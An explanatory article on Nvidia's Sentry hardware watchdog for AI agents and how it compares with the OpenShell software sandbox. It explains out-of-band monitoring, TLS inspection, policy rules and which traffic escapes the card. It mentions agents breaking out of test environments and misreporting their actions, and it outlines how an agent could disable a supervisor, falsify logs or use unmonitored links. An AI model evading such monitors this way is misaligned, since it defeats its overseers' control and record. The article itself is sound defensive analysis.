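# Nvidia Sentry: a hardware watchdog for AI agents, compared with other hardware-based monitors

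## What Sentry is and the hardware it runs on

Sentry is security software from Nvidia, the American company best known for the chips that run most large AI models. It monitors AI agents and enforces rules about which models, tools and data they may reach. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system, rather than on the processor where the agent does its work. The card sits in the same server, but the server's software does not control it. In the technical post *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, Nvidia (2026) describes the aim as protection that holds even when the rest of the machine cannot be trusted.

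Nvidia announced Sentry on 28 September 2026 as one half of its Open Agent Safety Platform. The other half is OpenShell, open-source software that runs agents in sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can read, change or contact. Nvidia (2026) cited recent reports from several leading AI labs that agents had broken out of their test environments and reached systems that should have been off limits, and that some had misreported what they did. If an agent can get past the controls on its own machine, the records on that machine become weak evidence of what happened, which is a reason to use a separate monitor.

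### Agents, harnesses and hosts

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or send an email. An AI agent is a model joined to a program called the harness, which sends the model its instructions, receives its replies and carries out the actions specified in them, known as tool calls. A tool can be a command line, a web browser, a customer database or anything else the harness can operate.

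Suppose a company wants an agent to find out why last month's invoices had the wrong totals. The harness sends the model the question and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to list the files in the billing folder, so the harness lists them and sends back the names. The model then requests the contents of one file. This can go on for hundreds of rounds, until the model replies with an explanation instead of another tool call. Only the harness accesses the billing folder directly, and after sending each result it waits for the model's next reply. The traffic between the two is therefore a good place to observe or interrupt an agent.

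The host is the server processor, memory and operating system on which the harness runs. In the invoice example, the host holds the billing files or the passwords that open them. Anyone who gains full control of the operating system can read and alter every other program on the host, including security software.

### The vocabulary of a separate watchdog

A data processing unit, or DPU, moves data in and out of a server as an ordinary network card does, but it can also examine that data and act on it. Nvidia's BlueField product page defines a DPU as a programmable processor that combines a CPU, a fast network interface and hardware accelerators. A company could, for instance, run its firewall on the DPU instead of the server, so an intruder who took over the server and deleted every security program on it would still face the firewall. The BlueField-4 can handle up to 800 gigabits of traffic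 per second, twice as much as its predecessor, the BlueField-3.

A monitor is out-of-band if it operates through hardware and channels that the monitored machine does not control. For example, a shop camera that sends its pictures to a guard in another building is out-of-band because a dishonest cashier who falsifies the till roll still cannot reach the recording. A log that a server writes about itself is not out-of-band, because the server controls the log.

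An inline check sits in the path of a request and makes it wait for a decision, as a ticket barrier holds a passenger until the gate opens. A camera above the barrier is not inline, because it can only help someone act after the passenger has gone through. Sentry's traffic checks can be both inline and out-of-band, because the card holds up the request and the host does not control the card. The summary at the top of Nvidia's technical post contrasts "inline" with "out of band" analysis, but "out of band" there seems to mean analysis that runs alongside the traffic without delaying it.

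A trust domain is a set of hardware and software that stays trustworthy even if everything outside it is compromised. For example, the chip in a bank card keeps its secret key inside and does its own calculations with it, even if the shop's payment terminal is infected with malware. Nvidia claims the same kind of separation for its BlueField cards. In a mid-2026 post on the cards' security software, Nvidia contrasts this with conventional security programs, which share a trust domain with the system they protect and so are compromised when it is.

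Data-centre operators usually verify what the card itself is running through attestation, a signed statement by hardware about its software. Before an operator relies on a card's reports, the card computes a digital fingerprint of the programs it has loaded, signs the fingerprint with a key that never leaves the chip, and sends it to the operator. The operator compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version, which a doctored program would not match. Attestation establishes which software is running but not that the software is free of bugs, which matters for any watchdog that contains a lot of code.

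### Where each part runs

Nvidia's reference layout uses three kinds of hardware to run and monitor an agent. The model runs on the graphics processors (GPUs) of a Vera Rubin system, Nvidia's current generation of AI computer. The harness and its tools run on Vera CPUs, which are general-purpose server processors. OpenShell, which confines the harness and tools, also runs on these CPUs. Sentry runs on the BlueField-4. Nvidia's September launch post and October technical post both name this chip specifically, rather than the BlueField family in general.

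The layout works because, according to Nvidia's technical post, the BlueField-4 card sits on the node's only path to the model. A node is one server among the many in a data centre. In the invoice example, the harness on the Vera CPU sends its request over the network to the BlueField-4, where DOCA Tower, a part of Sentry, can inspect it before it goes on to the GPUs. The reply comes back through the same card. If the model's reply includes a request for the harness to fetch something from another system, that traffic also has to leave through the card.

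A tool call that only changes a file on the host's disk produces no network traffic itself, so the card has nothing to intercept. For such calls, Sentry depends on another part, DOCA Argus, which reads the host's memory to detect what is running there. Both parts belong to DOCA, Nvidia's software framework for programs that run on BlueField chips.

Nvidia builds a BlueField-4 into every Vera Rubin NVL72 compute tray and every Vera CPU compute tray, the slide-in units that make up its racks, so customers who buy these racks already own the chip that Sentry needs. Running security software on the BlueField-4 instead of the host also leaves more processor time for the agents. This presumably explains Nvidia's claim, reported in *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026), that Sentry raises the number of agents a system can run by up to 20%.

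### How the design came together

DOCA Argus, the oldest part of Sentry, predates the Sentry name by well over a year. Nvidia announced it at the RSA security conference at the end of April 2025 as a tool for detecting attacks on AI workloads in general. It ran on the BlueField cards of the time, and Nvidia mostly had human intruders in mind. Nvidia announced the BlueField-4 in October 2025 and said it expected early availability during 2026 as part of the Vera Rubin platforms.

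OpenShell appeared in March 2026, and Nvidia described it at the time as an early preview. In June, GamesBeat's *Enterprise software companies partner to use Nvidia Agent Toolkit* reported that the business-software companies SAP and ServiceNow were putting it into products. Nvidia was also adapting its card-based security for agents. On 31 May it launched the BlueField-4 STX, a version of the chip for storage systems, with three security libraries. According to the independent note *Vera BlueField-4 STX*, one library intercepts file traffic, another intercepts network traffic, and the third, Argus, inspects host memory and reports to an outside security system.

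The Open Agent Safety Platform of 28 September combined OpenShell and Sentry in one design. On 21 October, at its GTC conference in Berlin, Nvidia presented the OpenShell Reference Architecture, which contains the same software and sets out the full hardware around it, including the Vera Rubin systems that run the models. Nvidia's BlueField page still describes Sentry as part of the Open Agent Safety Platform. The most recent announcements, at the Washington GTC on 1 December, concern OpenShell more than Sentry. The four points at the top of Nvidia's press release include a list of companies that have adopted OpenShell, but none mentions Sentry.

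### What a customer can get

Mascellino (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, on the day of the September launch, that OpenShell was broadly available as open source. The code is on GitHub.

Sentry's status is less clear. Nvidia describes it in the present tense, as something that already monitors and quarantines agents, and said on 21 October that the reference architecture was available immediately (Pogorelec, 2026, *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*). But a reference architecture is a recommended combination of parts for server makers and customers to build from, so it can be available before every part in it is.

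Nvidia's pages do not make clear whether Sentry is available yet. The next steps at the top of the September post link to OpenShell's code, a platform overview and an OpenShell tutorial, while those in the October post, which is about Sentry, link to the general DOCA libraries. Nvidia's BlueField page describes Sentry several times but gives no price or release date for it, and refers hardware buyers to Nvidia's partners and online marketplace. None of these pages offers Sentry's code for download or links to a manual for it. Nvidia may be supplying the software to selected customers, or planning to ship it with BlueField-4 systems. Based on public evidence up to early December 2026, Sentry is a design that Nvidia has described in some technical detail, with at least one component, Argus, that it was already offering to customers in 2025.

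Sentry is also optional, so a company can run its agents on OpenShell without a hardware watchdog. Mascellino called Sentry an optional hardware layer in September, and the October design did not change this. In the Q&A on its AI security page, Nvidia lists Sentry on BlueField-4 as a component of the reference architecture but says that OpenShell also runs on other CPU systems and requires neither Vera nor BlueField. Nvidia also extends the architecture to its RTX Spark, DGX Spark and DGX Station laptops and desktop workstations, but the systems it lists as having a built-in BlueField-4 are all data-centre equipment.

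### Who uses OpenShell, and who uses Sentry

This gap matters when interpreting the long lists of partners. Mascellino reported that more than 100 organisations were working with the Open Agent Safety Platform in September, among them Microsoft, SAP, Salesforce and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. "Working with the platform" could refer to either half of it. Where the reports describe what a company has built or plans to build, the software involved is nearly always OpenShell.

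| Company | What it is doing | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salesforce | Has connected OpenShell to its Slack messaging service, so that people can review an agent's activity and approve or reject requests for more permissions | Mascellino |
| SAP | Is embedding OpenShell in Joule Studio, its system for business agents | GamesBeat |
| ServiceNow | Uses OpenShell to apply policies to Arc, its desktop agent | GamesBeat |
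| BBVA and Santander | Are exploring the reference architecture as a framework for agent safety | Pogorelec |

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, is a more recent addition. At the Washington conference, *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) announced that OpenShell was coming to Perplexity's Portable Computer.

OpenAI's place in the announcements has shifted, though this may not mean much. Mascellino's account of the September launch names Anthropic as a participant but not OpenAI. In October OpenAI appeared in Gibson's list of model builders whose agents businesses can run on OpenShell, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX Super Intelligence, the rocket company's AI arm. In December neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the ten adopters that Nvidia named at the top of its press release.

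The October list is about compatibility, and being on it does not mean that OpenAI or SpaceX confines its own agents in OpenShell. Nvidia's *OpenShell* page invites users to bring open or closed models and any harness, so a bank could run an OpenAI agent inside OpenShell without OpenAI's involvement. Gibson adds that Nvidia is working with model builders on OpenShell deployments for their research, which would be a much more significant use, but does not name them.

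Neither Mascellino nor Pogorelec names a company that runs Sentry. The closest they come is ServiceNow's AI Passport, an integration that Nvidia says lets a business revoke an agent's access "across software and hardware within seconds", though Pogorelec does not specify the hardware.

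## Why limits on the agent's own machine are not enough

Most of the companies in Nvidia's announcements seem to use OpenShell without Sentry, so they rely on software that runs on the same machine as the agent. That software can stop a great deal, but the argument for Sentry is about cases where the machine itself fails.

### Limits below the harness

Nvidia's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, a post of 21 August 2026, describes two ways a company can try to control an agent. Behavioral controls are instructions to the model and checks built into the harness. Infrastructure controls restrict what the harness can reach, regardless of the model's output. The post argues that both are necessary but that only infrastructure controls set a hard limit, so security belongs in a layer below the harness.

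Checks in the harness rely on developers' assumptions about how the model behaves, which go out of date as models improve. Developers can also replace core parts of some harnesses with plugins, and a program that is so easy to modify cannot reliably protect its own safety checks. If the sandbox were a tool that the harness could call, the agent could run without calling it. Nvidia therefore wants the sandbox in place before the agent starts, with the harness, its plugins and its tools inside. Any helper agents get their own sandboxes, with limits they cannot exceed.

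### OpenShell's four parts

OpenShell, Nvidia's version of this lower layer, consists of a sandbox, a supervisor, a gateway and a policy prover (Nvidia, October 2026). Suppose a company wants a coding agent to read its code on GitHub, a site that stores software projects, but not to change anything there.

The agent, including its harness and tools, runs inside the sandbox. The kernel enforces the sandbox's limits. It is the core of the operating system and controls every program's access to files, memory and the network. By default the agent can write only to a few working folders, and it runs without administrator rights. According to Nvidia's OpenShell page, the limits also cover any code the agent writes and runs. An operator can change the network rules while the agent is working, but has to create a new sandbox to change the file and process limits.

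The supervisor checks every request that leaves the sandbox against the company's policy. It also keeps the real passwords and access keys away from the agent, and inserts them into a request only after it passes. If a malicious web page tricked the agent into trying to publish its GitHub key, the agent would have no real key to publish.

The gateway creates and removes the sandboxes, sends each supervisor its policy and receives the supervisors' logs. It can run on a developer's computer or as a shared service for a company.

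The policy prover uses formal logic to check whether a proposed policy stays within a limit set by the organisation, such as "no coding agent may change production code". If it doesn't, the prover gives a specific action that the policy would allow but the limit forbids. This is useful because permissions can come from several places, including the settings of outside services, and a reviewer could easily miss a combination that violates the limit. The prover cannot determine whether the limit is sensible or whether the supervisor enforces the policy correctly.

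### One read and one write

Nvidia's tutorial *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* follows such a request from start to finish. A new sandbox has no network permissions, so the first attempt to fetch a line of text from GitHub fails. The supervisor's proxy, a program that relays network traffic, rejects the connection and logs the destination, the program that tried to reach it and the reason for the refusal.

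The user then adds a policy that gives a named program read-only access to GitHub's API (its interface for other programs). The tutorial uses a simple download tool, but a company would name its agent's program instead. The new policy takes effect without a restart.

When the program asks for data again, it uses GET, the standard web request for reading. The proxy confirms that the program and the destination match the policy, decrypts the request to see its type, and lets it through. The program then tries to post a bug report to a GitHub project using POST, which sends new data. The policy permits connections to GitHub, so the proxy accepts the connection but refuses the request because POST is not on the read-only list. It returns an error naming the policy and logs what the program tried to do. In a second Nvidia tutorial, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code gets the same kind of refusal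 when it tries to write a file to a GitHub project.

Nvidia's *Default Policy Reference* explains that the proxy finds out which program sent a request by checking the kernel's records of open connections and running programs. An intruder who could falsify those records could make the proxy apply the wrong rule.

### What the agent and the supervisor share

Nvidia's descriptions of where the supervisor runs do not quite agree. The October post says that it runs completely separately from the sandbox. *How OpenShell Works*, in Nvidia's documentation, says that it runs inside every sandbox workload and starts the agent as a restricted child process. The design may have changed, or "sandbox" may have a narrower meaning in the October post. Either way, Nvidia's layout puts OpenShell on the same Vera CPUs as the agent. In an ordinary container setup, the agent and the supervisor share a kernel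 and the host's physical memory, and the same administrator account can control both.

The argument for a separate chip starts with the risk that an agent might gain the administrator's powers through a flaw in the kernel or another program with high privileges. It could then stop the supervisor, alter it, or read the keys it holds. On a developer's laptop, the gateway also runs under the developer's own account, according to Nvidia's OpenShell manual. A program that escaped into that account could probably change the policy as easily as the developer can.

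The problem is much older than AI agents. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) warned the US Air Force that a hostile user could modify an operating system to bypass or suspend its security controls. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. Earlier machines had served one user at a time, so operators could keep sensitive jobs apart. Shared machines held several users' programs in memory at once and relied on the operating system to separate them (Anderson, 1972, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*). Anderson thought an attacker would generally need to run their own programs to seize control of such a machine, and coding agents write and run programs as a normal part of their work.

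The same flaw can also make the log unreliable. The supervisor writes the log on the agent's machine and then sends it to the gateway. If the gateway is on another machine, the entries it has already received are safe. But after a takeover, the compromised machine could send nothing, or send false entries that look ordinary. Investigators would then have a reliable record only of what the agent did before the takeover.

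A monitor on the BlueField card can survive this failure, because administrator rights on the host do not extend to the card. If the coding agent disabled the supervisor and tried to change the company's code on GitHub, its request would still have to cross the card, where Sentry could block and record it if it recognised the request as forbidden. In its October post on Sentry, Nvidia also says that software boundaries "remain essential", so the card supplements OpenShell rather than replacing it.

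### A shared base that failed

A flaw in Nvidia's own software shows that this kind of failure is realistic. Many AI services run programs in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs, but shares the host's kernel. The Nvidia Container Toolkit gives containers access to the host's GPUs. In 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found that a malicious container could use a flaw in the toolkit to take full control of the host.

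The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* warned that on a shared GPU server, one customer could have stolen or manipulated the data and models of all the others. Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia on 17 May 2025 through the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, and Nvidia published a security bulletin on 15 July. Versions up to 1.17.7 were vulnerable. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists data tampering among the possible effects, so such a flaw threatens the machine's logs as well as its limits on the agent.

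Wiz found the flaw through research, not by investigating an attack, and it was in the toolkit rather than in OpenShell. But it shows that the shared base includes more than the kernel. A flaw in a helper program with high privileges was enough to break the isolation between a container and its host. Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit the year before.

Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, an analysis of the Sentry launch, calls the flaw an industry-wide risk because nearly every AI workload runs on Nvidia's code. The same worry applies to Sentry, since if many data centres come to rely on it, a serious bug could affect them all.

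### Anderson's test for a security monitor

Anderson's study also provides a standard for judging both of Nvidia's designs. Its central idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that decides whether each program or person may use each piece of data. It has to meet three requirements:

- **Always invoked:** every attempt to use the data goes through the monitor.
- **Tamper-proof:** nobody can alter the monitor or its records without authorisation.
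- **Small enough to verify:** people can analyse and test the whole mechanism.

The size requirement follows from the limits of ordinary testing. Anderson reported that every known "tiger team", a group that tries to break into a system to test it, had succeeded. Even a failed attempt would have proved little, since the team might have missed a flaw.

| Requirement | OpenShell | Sentry |
| --- | --- | --- |
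| Always invoked | Mostly, if the policy is detailed enough | For the agent's network traffic, but not for actions inside the host |
| Tamper-proof | Only while the host's kernel and administrator account are secure | Stronger, because control of the host does not give control of the card |
| Small enough to verify | No | Probably not |

OpenShell does better than Sentry on the first requirement because it operates where the agent opens files, starts programs and makes connections. Its gaps depend largely on its settings. According to Nvidia's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the proxy does not read the contents of a connection if the policy gives a destination but no protocol. A policy that listed GitHub this way would not stop the coding agent from writing to it. The file limits also depend on which protections the host's kernel supports, so they may be weaker on an old system.

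Sentry can see much of the network's traffic, but published descriptions differ on how much. WWT, a company that builds data-centre systems, says that all Ethernet traffic between racks crosses a BlueField-4, while direct GPU-to-GPU traffic within a rack does not. Some training traffic between racks also goes through other network cards. Nvidia says that in Vera Rubin systems the BlueField-4 controls all network traffic to and from a compute node. Both descriptions can be true, because the BlueField-4 can set rules for the other cards without the traffic passing through it. The difference probably matters little for agents, whose harnesses run on CPUs and do not normally use the GPU links.

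Sentry's main advantage is its resistance to tampering, but the card has its own software and administrators, and other kinds of separate server controllers have had serious flaws.

Neither design comes close to meeting the size requirement. OpenShell depends on the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. Sentry doesn't depend on the host's kernel, but it runs a general-purpose network proxy called Envoy, a rules engine, AI models that classify the agent's messages, and software that interprets the host's memory, all on top of the card's own operating system. Nobody can test an AI classifier on every possible message. Much of this software also processes material the agent produces, so a hostile agent can probe it for bugs.

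Nvidia's August post proposes a sensible partial remedy, in which warning signs such as anomaly scores may reduce an agent's access but must never increase it. If Sentry follows this principle, a mistaken classifier could block legitimate work or miss an attack, but it could not grant access that the fixed rules deny.

The strongest argument for Sentry is therefore that an agent would have to defeat two separate systems, not that either can be proven secure. But the two are not completely independent, because both use Open Policy Agent, an open-source rules engine, and a bug in it could affect both. Administrators might also copy the same mistaken rule into each.

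### The case for software alone

Anderson's study recommended fixing weak operating systems by designing security into them from the start, not by adding a second computer to watch the first. A similar argument for relying on software today is that if containers are weak barriers, a company can use stronger ones.

After the Container Toolkit flaw, Wiz advised using at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. OpenShell supports small virtual machines on Linux and macOS. If the supervisor runs inside the virtual machine with the agent, the agent could still use a kernel flaw to disable the supervisor, but the host would remain protected, along with any logs that had already left the virtual machine. This gives a company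 some of the benefit of a separate chip without requiring new hardware.

Software is also much easier to adopt, since OpenShell runs on ordinary Linux and Mac computers, while Sentry needs a BlueField-4. Tigera, a network-security company with its own interest in this market, endorses OpenShell's approach in *NVIDIA OpenShell Secures the Agent. Who Governs the Fleet?*, noting that an agent cannot leak a credential it never received. This protection works on any machine, as long as the agent cannot break out of the sandbox.

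The best argument against relying on a second chip is that many failures happen without the agent breaking through a barrier. Nvidia's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that coding agents run command-line tools with the user's permissions. The August post lists six common security gaps, including excessive access, untrusted documents that redirect an agent, and permitted APIs with unintended effects. A separate monitor would help most directly with another of the six, incomplete audit records. The others mostly require better rules and narrower permissions.

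Suppose the company with the invoice problem gives its agent a key that can issue refunds as well as read bills, because that key was the easiest to create. A customer's email in the billing folder contains a hidden instruction to refund the sender, and the agent follows it. OpenShell lets the request through because the policy allows refunds. Sentry would probably do so too if its rules gave the agent the same permission. A read-only key would have prevented the loss with little extra work. Nvidia acknowledges the general problem in the August post, writing that "policy can still be wrong".

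Nvidia's explanation of the recent breakouts partly supports both sides. Its September launch post attributes them to a combination of tools, time, ambiguous instructions and a push for agents to think creatively, rather than to a single new capability. Clearer instructions and fewer tools might have prevented some of them. But an agent with plenty of time and many tools is also more likely to find a flaw that its operators missed.

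The value of a separate chip therefore depends on the agent's work. The August post describes four security levels for agents. At the lowest, an agent writes code with disposable data and has no credentials for live systems, so a well-configured sandbox is probably enough. The highest covers frontier models, models without their usual safeguards and agents that deliberately test a system's defences. Nvidia recommends automatic quarantine and the strongest available isolation for these. These agents are the most likely to find a flaw in the kernel, so their operators have the most reason to keep a monitor and a record outside the agent's machine.

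## How Sentry checks an agent's traffic

DOCA Tower is the part of Sentry that checks an agent's network traffic. Nvidia built it on Envoy, an open-source proxy that many companies use to relay and filter traffic between their services. Tower is a transparent proxy, so the harness doesn't have to be configured to use it. The harness addresses its request to the model as usual, and the card diverts the request to Tower on the way out. If an agent rewrote its own network settings, its traffic would still go to Tower.

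The encrypted connection from the agent's machine ends at Tower, which reads the request, checks it against the operator's rules, and forwards or refuses it. Tower can inspect the replies in the same way.

### Ending the encrypted connection

Harnesses normally encrypt their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that also secures web browsing. Without decrypting this traffic, a card can still detect which server the agent contacted, when, and how much data it sent. Nvidia offers this simpler filtering through DOCA Flow, a library that can turn a BlueField card into a firewall that tracks connections, including encrypted ones. Such a firewall could block the invoice agent from contacting an unknown website. But if the same billing server handles both invoices and refunds, the firewall could not distinguish a request to read an invoice from a request to issue a refund.

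TLS is designed to stop anyone between the two ends of a connection from reading the messages. Nvidia's *DOCA Documentation v1.5.4 (2022 LTS U4)* describes the opening exchange, or handshake. The client sends a random number and a list of the encryption methods it supports. The server picks a method and returns its own random number, usually with a certificate that contains its public key. The two sides then agree on a secret key for the rest of the connection. The certificate is a signed statement that the public key belongs to a particular name, such as a model provider's. The client accepts it only if the signature traces back to a certificate authority, an organisation the client already trusts to vouch for names.

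A proxy that only forwards these messages doesn't obtain the secret key, so Tower has to take the server's place to read the traffic. This is called TLS termination. Tower completes the handshake with the agent's machine, decrypts the request, and normally opens a second encrypted connection to the real destination. Between the two connections, the text is readable on the card.

The setup this requires depends on who runs the model. A company that runs its own model can put the model service's certificate and private key on the card. Nvidia's diagram of the system also shows models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the far side of the card, and an outside provider will not hand over its private key. The usual solution is a private certificate authority, which companies have long used to inspect their employees' web traffic. The operator creates one, adds it to the authorities that the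 agent's machine trusts, and lets the proxy issue a substitute certificate for each outside server.

Nvidia's account does not make clear who would create and hold these keys. The authority's private key is safest on the card or in a separate key store, because an intruder who found it on the host could impersonate any server to every machine that trusts the authority. Tower also has to check the real server's certificate carefully, since the agent's machine sees only the substitute. Some programs reject substitute certificates, so the operator has to either block their traffic or let it through unread.

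OpenShell's supervisor also decrypts requests before they leave the host. If a company uses both systems, the supervisor presumably encrypts each request again and sends it to the card, so it would have to trust Tower's certificate. The supervisor inserts the real passwords and access keys before sending the request, so Tower could read credentials that OpenShell hides from the agent.

### Testing a request against the rules

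Tower evaluates the decrypted request with Open Policy Agent, the rules engine that OpenShell also uses. The proxy describes the request to the engine as a set of fields, such as the agent's identity, the destination and the type of request. The engine compares these fields with the rules and returns a decision, which the proxy carries out. An operator can therefore change the rules without modifying the proxy.

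A simple policy for the invoice agent might look like this in pseudocode:

```
refuse every request, except:

allow if agent is "invoice-checker"
     and destination is "approved-model"
     and every tool offered to the model is in
         [list_files, read_file, get_invoice]

allow if agent is "invoice-checker"
     and destination is "billing-server"
     and method is GET
     and path starts with "/invoices/"
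```

If the agent tried to issue a refund by sending a POST request to "/refunds/", Tower would reject the request because nothing in the policy allows it. The same fields always produce the same decision, which makes the policy easy to test in advance. Rules can also use evidence from the host's memory, such as whether the harness is an approved version.

Checking the method does not always work. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets any harness use any compatible tool. Over the web, MCP sends each tool call as a POST request to a single address, whether the call reads data or changes it. A useful rule for MCP has to check the tool's name and inputs in the message, so the operator needs to know what each tool does.

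### One round of the invoice job

Suppose the invoice agent's harness has just read a billing file from the host's disk. Reading the file produced no network traffic, but the harness now has to send the contents to the model. It usually also sends the instructions, the list of tools and the earlier conversation, because many model services keep no memory between requests. Tower can read all of this, so it detects many local actions one step late, as long as the harness reports them accurately. A compromised harness could leave out an action or make up a result.

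Tower forwards the request, and the model replies with a call to `get_invoice` for invoice 1042. The reply reaches the card before the harness, so Tower can read the proposed action before anything carries it out. Tower could even block a call that would run entirely on the host, such as a command to delete the billing folder. Blocking works best when the harm is obvious from the text. If the reply is a call to run a script that the model wrote 20 rounds earlier, it may contain only the script's name.

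The harness then sends a GET request to the billing server for invoice 1042. Tower can read the path, the invoice number and the server's response if the server uses a protocol that Tower can parse. The card now has evidence of both the model's instruction and the harness's action. According to the summary of its September launch post, Nvidia designed Sentry to link agent interactions, policy decisions and tool access in its activity records. If the model's instruction was to read invoice 1042 but the harness tried to refund it, the linked record would give investigators good reason to suspect the harness.

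Several model providers offer tools such as web search or code execution that run on the provider's own machines. Tower can read the request that makes such a tool available and whatever the provider sends back, but not the traffic in between, which doesn't pass through the card. The example policy addresses this by limiting which tools the harness may offer the model, and the operator could leave the provider's tools off the list.

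### Classifiers, inline or on a copy

Fixed rules work well when the operator can describe a bad request in advance, but less well when an agent's permitted requests add up to something the operator did not want. The invoice agent might read expense claims, then employment contracts, then board minutes, all from folders its policy allows. To catch this, Sentry uses what Nvidia calls specialized AI models to classify the agent's communications and detect behavioral drift, which presumably means a departure from the agent's normal behaviour or assigned job.

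An inline classifier holds each message until it has checked it, so Tower can block a bad message before it arrives. The checks also slow the job down. If each took 100 milliseconds, a job with 300 rounds and a check in each direction would take an extra minute. That hardly matters for an hour-long job, but a larger classifier that needed a full second per check would add ten minutes. Models usually send their replies a few words at a time, so the classifier may have to wait for a complete tool call before checking it. This adds little delay, because most harnesses need the complete call before they can act on it.

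A classifier that works on a copy causes almost no delay, because the original message goes straight through. But if the agent sent a customer list to an outside address, the list would already have been sent before the classifier finished, and a quarantine could only prevent further damage. Working on a copy also gives the classifier time for more thorough analysis, using a larger model and considering the whole job. Nvidia says that BlueField cards can send security data to GPU systems for this kind of analysis and then enforce the resulting policies on the card.

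The choice between holding a message and copying it should depend on whether the operator could undo the action. It makes sense to hold messages that move money, publish something or send data outside the company, and to copy most of the rest. Copying also works well for catching drift that builds up over dozens of messages, because detecting it a few seconds late rarely matters.

Nvidia does not appear to have published the accuracy of these classifiers or the delay that Tower adds. Accuracy matters a great deal for long jobs. If an agent exchanges 500 harmless messages and the classifier has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the agent has about a 0.7% chance of finishing without a false alarm. With an error rate of one in 10,000, that chance rises to about 95%. Real errors are not independent, because each request repeats much of the one before, but an inline classifier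 still needs a very low false-alarm rate. An operator can achieve this by flagging only the most suspicious messages, but would then miss more attacks.

### What the 800 Gb/s figure means

In its mid-2026 post on DOCA, Nvidia says the card's security software can enforce network and file access policies at up to 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s). GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils security tech for Vera Bluefield-4 STX* gives the same figure for the storage version of the card. Both claims are about the DOCA security software in general, and neither mentions Tower.

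The 800 Gb/s figure is also the top speed of the card's network connection. Nvidia uses the name Scale-In for the network that connects AI servers to users, data and outside services. According to its post on Scale-In, specialised circuits on the card handle packets, encryption and firewall rules at up to 800 Gb/s, while a 64-core processor runs the policy and management software. Judging the meaning of a conversation is a different kind of work from matching an address against a list, so the 800 Gb/s figure probably does not apply to Tower's classifiers.

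A test on the previous card, the BlueField-3, supports this reading. Tetrate, a company that sells software based on Envoy, reported doubling Envoy's throughput by moving encryption from the card's general-purpose cores to dedicated hardware. The cores still ran all the rules about the contents of requests. If the cores were the bottleneck, encryption had been taking about half of their time. Nvidia says the BlueField-4's processor has six times the computing power, but Tetrate's result does not show how fast Tower would run on it.

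Agents are unlikely to use up the available bandwidth. Nvidia says that one rack of Vera CPUs can support more than 11,000 agent environments at once. If each sent the model a megabyte of text (a very long conversation) every ten seconds, the rack would produce about 9 Gb/s, roughly 1% of what a single BlueField-4 can carry. But Tower would have to open and evaluate 1,100 requests a second, and a classifier that read every request in full would have to process more than a gigabyte of text a second. Reading only the new part of each conversation would avoid most of this processing.

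Opening connections also takes computing power. *Agentic AI at Scale*, a white paper from rival chipmaker Marvell, says that TLS handshakes and login checks for MCP sessions can use most of the available computing power and make delays less predictable. Marvell is promoting its own card as the solution, so it has a reason to stress the problem. Still, a buyer would learn more from the number of requests Tower can check per second, and the delay for each, than from a figure in gigabits.

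### Traffic that does not pass through the card

A proxy can check every request only if the agent has no other way out. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts the Envoy project, published a software version of this approach using the NGINX proxy. In that version, firewall rules on the machine drop all outgoing traffic that does not go through the proxy, but someone who gained administrator rights on the machine could delete those rules. The BlueField-4 removes that weakness for the traffic it carries, because the host cannot change the card's rules.

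However, the card carries only some of the server's traffic. Each Vera Rubin compute tray has 7.2 terabits per second of network capacity. Only 0.8 of that, or one-ninth, goes through the BlueField-4, which carries the "north-south" traffic between the server and the users, storage and services around it. The other 6.4 terabits are for "east-west" traffic, mostly between GPU servers working on the same model, and go through separate network cards called ConnectX-9. BlueField also collects telemetry, which is data about what the system is doing. In an interview for SiliconANGLE's *AI networking adds security* (2026), Gilad Shainer, Nvidia's head of networking, described it as "collecting telemetry from everything, from memory, from storage". Tower is only one source of this data.

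Nvidia keeps the two apart because the BlueField-4 would otherwise become a bottleneck. BlueField Astra, which Nvidia announced at the CES trade show in January 2026, still lets the BlueField-4 control the other cards. In earlier designs, software on the host configured the network cards, so an intruder who controlled the host might have been able to reconfigure them. With Astra, the BlueField-4 programs and monitors each ConnectX-9 card over a direct connection that doesn't go through the host. The host can send data through the ConnectX-9 but cannot change its settings.

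The ConnectX-9 then enforces the rules in its own hardware. A cloud company could use this to stop one customer's GPU servers from contacting another's, even if a customer took full control of its server. But the rules only control which machines may communicate. Nvidia does not describe Astra as sending the contents of the traffic to Tower, and doing so would bring back the bottleneck.

| Traffic or action | Route | What the card can check |
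| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's requests to models, tools and websites | BlueField-4 | Contents, if Tower can decrypt them |
| East-west Ethernet between GPU servers | ConnectX-9 | Connections, through rules set with Astra |
| InfiniBand, another type of network between servers | ConnectX-9 | Not the contents |
| NVLink, which joins GPUs within a rack | Directly between GPUs | Nothing through Tower |
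| Files on network storage that appears as a local drive | BlueField-4, if the operator uses DOCA Vault | The program, the file and the type of access |
| Files and programs on the host itself | None | Only what appears in the agent's messages, apart from memory evidence |

WWT describes the same gaps for NVLink and InfiniBand. They matter most if an agent works on the GPU servers themselves, such as by training a model, because it could move data to another server over the east-west network without Tower reading it. An operator can limit the damage by using Astra to keep that network closed to the outside, so that any data leaving the data centre still has to cross a BlueField-4.

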